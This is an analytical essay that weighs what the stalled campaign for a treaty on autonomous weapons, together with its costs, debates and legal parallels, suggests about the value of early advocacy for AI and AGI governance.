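- National governments will certainly be involved with the weapons and probably with AGI.
- Secrecy is likely, and some information is dangerous to publish.
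- Both raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility, perhaps more explicitly in the case of weapons.
- People may be unable to predict or control what the systems do.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

Most of these parallels concern the dangers of the two technologies. They are good reasons to worry about both, but a campaign's chances depend more on who wants the technology and who can block a rule. Only the parallels about racing, armies and governments are relevant to those factors.

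Aguirre's practical argument was that rival military powers would need institutions, methods and experienced people to govern AGI together. These would take time to build, and states could develop them by working on autonomous weapons first. He called this the "easiest possible opportunity" for a win among military powers, because the public disliked the weapons, most AI researchers opposed an arms race, and no strong interest group was pushing for them.

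States have not agreed on a treaty restricting autonomous weapons. If that was the easiest AI agreement to reach, a treaty on AGI among the same powers looks less likely now than it did in 2020. Some of the experience may still be useful, since diplomats who argued for years about human control presumably learned something about AI. But without an agreement there is no precedent, and after thirteen years governments may have concluded that military AI is very hard to restrict.

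The stall is also a reason to doubt that this was ever the easiest case. A critic who had already written against a ban made this point at the time, in a forum reply to Aguirre. The critic expected that defence companies could come to support the weapons and that national security could become a "formidable force" in domestic politics, and thought agreements on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity would surely be easier. AI weapons looked fairly easy to regulate in 2020, the critic argued, but that would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". This forecast has held up well. The critic's argument that the lack of publicly known *Slaughterbots*-style drones suggested they were not very useful has held up less well.

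Aguirre answered that agreements on those other subjects might be easy because little depended on them. He wanted to show that states could agree on something that mattered to armies. That is a fair reply, but it weakens his claim that autonomous weapons were an easy case. We would learn a lot about AGI from an agreement on these weapons only if armies had something to lose, and in that case an agreement was never likely to be easy to get.

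The two also disagreed about precedents. The critic doubted that the landmine treaty offered much guidance on coordinating on AGI. Aguirre again pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention. However, the United States had already renounced biological weapons for its own reasons, so the convention is a good precedent for banning something a great power does not much want. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

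Aguirre also posted the piece on LessWrong, where a reader named Ben raised two further objections. Ben thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science and engineering or on profitable services. If so, it wasn't obvious to him that treaties about warfare were the right tool. He also feared that a pointless treaty would use up the goodwill that governments and companies had towards regulation. Aguirre doubted that goodwill was in limited supply, since one agreement can make the next one easier. But he conceded that if AGI developed in the private sector, with armies and governments secondary, the work on weapons would be "less relevant and precedent-setting". That concession matters more now that a few companies build the leading models, even though the Pentagon is an important customer.

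### Four readings of the record

People can accept everything in the diplomatic record and still draw different lessons from it about early advocacy on AI.

#### Technical work was the better use of effort

On this view, early advocacy produces talk, and people who worried about AI in the 2010s were right to concentrate on research. No one in the debate over the Campaign seems to have argued exactly this, but a 2017 comment implies much of it. When the Future of Life Institute published the company leaders' letter that August, Freitas-Groff asked in *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* (2017) whether the cause needed a public movement. A commenter gave three reasons to prefer research or targeted outreach: a movement might antagonise AI researchers; the alignment problem, how to make AI systems do what people intend, is hard to explain to newcomers;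 and research could still remove a lot of uncertainty in such a young field.

The best argument for this reading is that research keeps its value whether or not governments agree to anything. A regulator can require a safety test only if somebody has devised one. In 2013 nobody could have written good rules for today's language models, because nobody knew what they would be like. The Campaign, by contrast, spent thirteen years asking for a treaty without getting one, and most of what it did achieve is of little use for any other purpose.

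The record measures the Campaign only against its own goal, not against what the same people would have discovered in a laboratory, and most of them were disarmament professionals who would never have become AI researchers. The Campaign also did not antagonise the field, since thousands of AI researchers signed the 2015 letter. Signing was easy for them, though, because few of them built weapons. A campaign to slow down AI itself would have asked them to restrict their own work.

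Freitas-Groff found the point about research plausible. As a compromise, he suggested starting to build a movement where there was less uncertainty, perhaps by supporting the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and holding off on a mass movement about AGI. He had also raised a good question in 2017 about what would happen if the UN adopted something too weak.

#### Groundwork pays off late

The Campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, states the second view most clearly. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, written before the November 2026 conference, she said that a decade of work in the CCW had "laid a strong foundation" for a treaty. Aguirre's hope that states would gain experience is a version of the same idea.

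This view has some historical support. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, no campaign could have forced a treaty by 2026, but a campaign can make sure that a draft and a group of willing governments exist when a crisis comes. He also notes that human rights law grew out of commitments that many states joined but that required little of them. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and the two binding covenants only in 1966, so thirteen years of non-binding texts is not unusually long.

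Almost any delay is compatible with this reading, so testing it requires a deadline. The obvious one is 2028, when the Group of Governmental Experts has to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. The reading also assumes that the early years made a difference, but much of the detailed text dates from 2024 or later, when AI was already famous, and a campaign that started in 2020 might have reached the same point.

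Advocacy that succeeds late achieves less if armies deploy the technology before there are rules. Van Rooijen wrote that states and companies were already developing and deploying these technologies with few constraints. Stop Killer Robots has therefore widened its work to include AI that recommends targets, and in 2025 it began asking investors to support a treaty. A treaty is still the coalition's main goal, but the coalition no longer relies only on diplomatic talks.

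#### The goal and the forum were wrong

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, blamed the method. In its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, from about 2022, it took the danger very seriously and considered the subject underfunded, but concluded that a formal treaty or "killer robot ban" was "not the most tractable solution". It advised donors to focus on strategic risks, such as the effect of autonomous systems on nuclear stability, and on the few states most likely to build the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two of them. It recommended research and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information or agreeing on how to handle incidents, which make an accidental war less likely without banning anything.

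This advice avoids the problem that held up the CCW, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing does not need Russia's consent. A measure that prevents accidents can also benefit both armies. Matthijs Maas, whose book on AI governance Chesterman reviews, is similarly doubtful about banning AI techniques, since many have both civilian and military uses. He thinks red lines have worked better, and that one against military AI in nuclear command and control appears to be gaining support. Ben, on LessWrong, had argued that advocates should write a workable proposal before they start a campaign. The Campaign launched in 2013 but did not adopt its two-tier approach until 2021.

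In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), Matt Lerner, the charity's head of research, judged that the threat had moved much closer. A forecast cited in the original report, of an autonomous assassination by 2025, had not come true. But Ukrainian drones could kill a soldier for around $1,000, not far from the $400 that Aguirre had estimated for mass-produced killer drones. Pilots still fly most of Ukraine's drones, so the comparison is only of cost, not autonomy. Lerner was pleased that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and that the United States put this into law a few weeks later. Founders Pledge had helped pay for unofficial talks between American and Chinese representatives beforehand.

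The Biden–Xi commitment shows that two rivals can agree on a limit to military AI while a larger group cannot agree. It is further evidence that autonomous weapons were not the easiest case. But Lerner's claim that the commitment was "the product of years of patient, often boring work" comes from an organisation that funded some of that work. The commitment is not a treaty, and neither side gave up much, since few generals want a machine to start a nuclear war. No similar deal on autonomous weapons has followed. Lerner did not return to the question of a treaty ban, so it is unclear whether the charity would still give the same advice. By the standard applied to the Campaign, the charity's preferred route has also produced a non-binding text between governments, though with the two most important signatories and on a much narrower subject.

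The charity also had a different goal from the Campaign. It mainly wanted to prevent wars between great powers, while the Campaign wanted to stop machines from killing people in any war. A hotline between two governments might be excellent for preventing a war between them but do nothing to stop machines from killing people in wars that still happen.

#### The case is too unlike AI safety to count

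No one in these exchanges dismissed the comparison entirely, but Ben came close when he questioned whether treaties about warfare were an appropriate tool for AGI. Chesterman implies a similar doubt. He treats military AI and advanced AI as subjects discussed by mostly separate groups of experts, and he thinks the greatest barrier to governing advanced AI is the concentration of power in a few private companies. Armies and the consensus rule did the most to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons, and many AI policy proposals need neither an army's consent nor a unanimous vote.

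This view is the most persuasive of the four for some kinds of AI policy and the least persuasive for others. A proposal for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development would face much the same governments as the Campaign did, and those governments would probably have even more to lose.

### Which differences matter

| Demand | Who has to agree | What armies would give up | Likeness to the Campaign's case |
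|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty to halt or limit advanced AI | Rival military powers | Possibly a great deal | Close |
| A narrow commitment between two powers | Two governments | Usually little | Partial |
| National safety rules for AI companies | One legislature or regulator | Little, if military uses are exempt | Weak |
| Voluntary limits by companies | A few firms | Little, while other suppliers exist | Weak |

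The difference in military value should change the lesson most. Chesterman observes that governments' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments on autonomous weapons "tended to vary inversely with capacity to deploy such systems". Advanced AI could help an army with far more than choosing targets, including intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons design. If military value explains the stalemate in Geneva, it should make a strong treaty on advanced AI even harder to reach. Military value is much less of an obstacle to a law that makes companies test their products or report accidents.

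Domestic law also avoids the consensus rule. A parliament can pass a bill over the objections of the country's largest companies, while Russia alone could block action at the CCW. But the next government can reverse domestic policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. Later, concerned about cybersecurity, it arranged voluntary government reviews of new models before their release. American policy changed several times in less than two years, while the CCW has made little progress since 2013. Advocates who prepare for domestic politics can therefore expect more opportunities than at the CCW, but also more reversals.

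The small number of companies developing advanced AI both helps and hinders advocacy. According to Chesterman, a handful of firms in a few countries control the computing power, the models and their release. That makes advanced AI easier to supervise than a drone that dozens of armies can build from commercial parts. But these companies have an enormous financial interest in the outcome, and much of the economy now depends on their success. Aguirre counted weak corporate interest among the advantages of working on autonomous weapons. Chesterman adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. At a UN summit in 2024, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but they only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

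Company lobbying is still a weaker obstacle than a veto, because an AI company can delay or dilute a law but has no formal power to stop one. The failure in Geneva is therefore a poor guide to the chances of a national law, and the Campaign's early success in getting attention may be a better guide.

### Binding law for civilian AI

Two pieces of binding AI law arrived while the weapons talks were making no progress. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe can also join the treaty.

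Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI restricts military AI. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system for civilian use, the Act covers that use. The convention excludes national defence. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international law, including human rights law.

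Aguirre had described this pattern in 2020. He wrote that the institutions governing civilian AI deliberately left out military subjects to make agreement easier, and so avoided the questions of power that would dominate a race for AGI. Both laws fit his description, although the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states, also help explain the exclusions. The laws show that governments will accept binding rules on AI within a few years, but give no sign that they will accept such rules for their own armed forces.

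The AI Act also offers some evidence that early work helps once an issue gets attention. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT was released, and lawmakers then hurried to add rules for generative AI to the existing bill. Without it, they would have had to start from nothing in 2023. But that early work was a draft law from an institution with the power to propose one. An outside group might have waited as long as the Campaign has.

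Nothing here supports Ben's fear about goodwill. European governments adopted both texts after a decade of frustrating talks on autonomous weapons. But different officials handled the two subjects, and nothing indicates that the weapons talks helped either text. The campaign seems to have had little effect, good or bad, on the AI law that governments passed.

### What the Campaign cost

The Campaign was cheap, and at first it ran almost entirely on its members' time. It had no dedicated staff until 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2018 Activity Report* (2021). Human Rights Watch employed its coordinator, Mary Wareham. Its early foundation support included two grants of $25,000, in the financial years 2015 and 2017. Austria became the first government to contribute, with €6,500 in September 2018. Several anonymous donors then gave through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, and the Campaign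 raised $1.2 million for its 2019 budget.

| Period | Spending |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2020 | 1,320,190 |
| Year to March 2021 | 1,117,869 |
| Year to March 2024 | 1,961,894 |
| Year to March 2025 | 1,834,096 |
| August to December 2025 | About 481,000 Swiss francs |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022), and those for 2024 and 2025 from Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report*. Mines Action Canada, a member of the coalition, managed the coalition's money in those years. Neither set of accounts specifies whether the dollars are Canadian or US. The last row covers the first months of the new Swiss association, which took over the finances gradually, so it probably understates total spending.

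The Campaign's spending in these four full years totals about $6.2 million. If the two years between them cost about the same, it has probably spent around $10 million since 2013, give or take a few million. That estimate excludes salaries at member organisations and the Future of Life Institute's spending on letters and films. It is about a twentieth of the $200 million ceiling on a single Pentagon contract for advanced AI in 2025.

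The Campaign spent relatively little of its money on the talks themselves. In the year to March 2020, it spent about 77,000 on CCW meetings and 423,000 on national and thematic programmes. As the Campaign continued to grow, Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists small grants totalling $232,280 for work that included national activities in 26 countries. Opinion polling cost only 15,644 in the year to March 2020 and 23,300 in the next.

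The Campaign's clearest success, getting the CCW to hold talks in 2013, came when it had hardly any money of its own. Its budget later grew to more than a million a year, but this has not produced a binding rule. Several things changed in between, so this does not prove that the later spending was wasted, and that spending may have helped win over the governments that now want negotiations. Still, the timing suggests that a small group can get a neglected AI issue onto an agenda with very little money, and that more money does not easily overcome a military power's objection.

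The accounts also show that the public's opposition to the weapons brought the Campaign little money. In the year to March 2019, when Ipsos found broad opposition, members of the public gave the Campaign close to $1,000 online. In the year to March 2021, foundations provided about 97% of its income. In 2025 it was still looking for more donors and multi-year funding. A campaign on advanced AI started in the same period would probably also have depended on a few rich donors.

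A campaign this cheap can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that such campaigns cost 10 million dollars each and one in ten wins a treaty. Each treaty would then cost 100 million dollars on average, which is very little if it prevents even one small war. A more serious argument for doing research instead is that the early AI safety community had few skilled people, though the Campaign took up only a small part of their time.

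### A worked update

Some simple arithmetic helps to show how much one case should change a person's mind. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose someone in 2013 was 50% confident that early advocacy usually yields binding law. If that view is right, the chance of no treaty by 2026 might have been 0.5, since even a good campaign can take a long time. If early advocacy usually fails, the chance might have been 0.9. Multiplying the starting belief in each view by the chance of no treaty under that view gives 0.25 for the first (0.5 × 0.5) and 0.45 for the second (0.5 × 0.9). The updated belief in the first view is 0.25 divided by the total of 0.70, or about 36%.

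If military interest would have blocked a treaty almost regardless of how well early advocacy works elsewhere, the chance of no treaty under the hopeful view rises to 0.85, and belief in that view falls only to about 49%. The failure is then almost equally likely under both views, so it is very weak evidence about which is right.

| Assumption about this case | Chance of no treaty if early advocacy usually works | Chance of no treaty if it usually fails | Belief afterwards |
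|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy had a real chance | 0.5 | 0.9 | About 36% |
| Military interest would have blocked a treaty almost regardless | 0.85 | 0.9 | About 49% |
| Even odds on the two assumptions above | 0.675 | 0.9 | About 43% |

The result also depends on where a person starts. Someone who began at 80%, perhaps because of the landmine and cluster munition bans, would end at about 69% on the first assumption and 79% on the second. None of these people should conclude from this case alone that early advocacy is useless.

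The Campaign can make a person less confident that early advocacy wins laws but more confident in a more modest claim, that it can get governments to start talking. The CCW agreed to hold talks less than seven months after the Campaign's launch. If that agreement had a 60% chance of happening when early advocacy is good at setting agendas and a 20% chance when it is not, someone who was 50% confident that early advocacy is good at setting agendas would become 75% confident.

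A single later event could also outweigh the whole update. Suppose the person now at 36% thinks a binding protocol by 2028 has a 30% chance if the hopeful view is right and a 5% chance if its rival is. Their confidence in the hopeful view would rise to about 77% if states adopt a protocol by then, and fall to about 29% if they don't.

The assumption about military interest lets people keep a general belief in early advocacy, because it treats autonomous weapons as an unusually hard case. But anyone who relies on it should also expect a treaty on advanced AI to be at least as hard to achieve, if that treaty would deny armies something they badly want. They can still be hopeful about safety laws for companies, though the Campaign's failure is then very little evidence about those laws either way.
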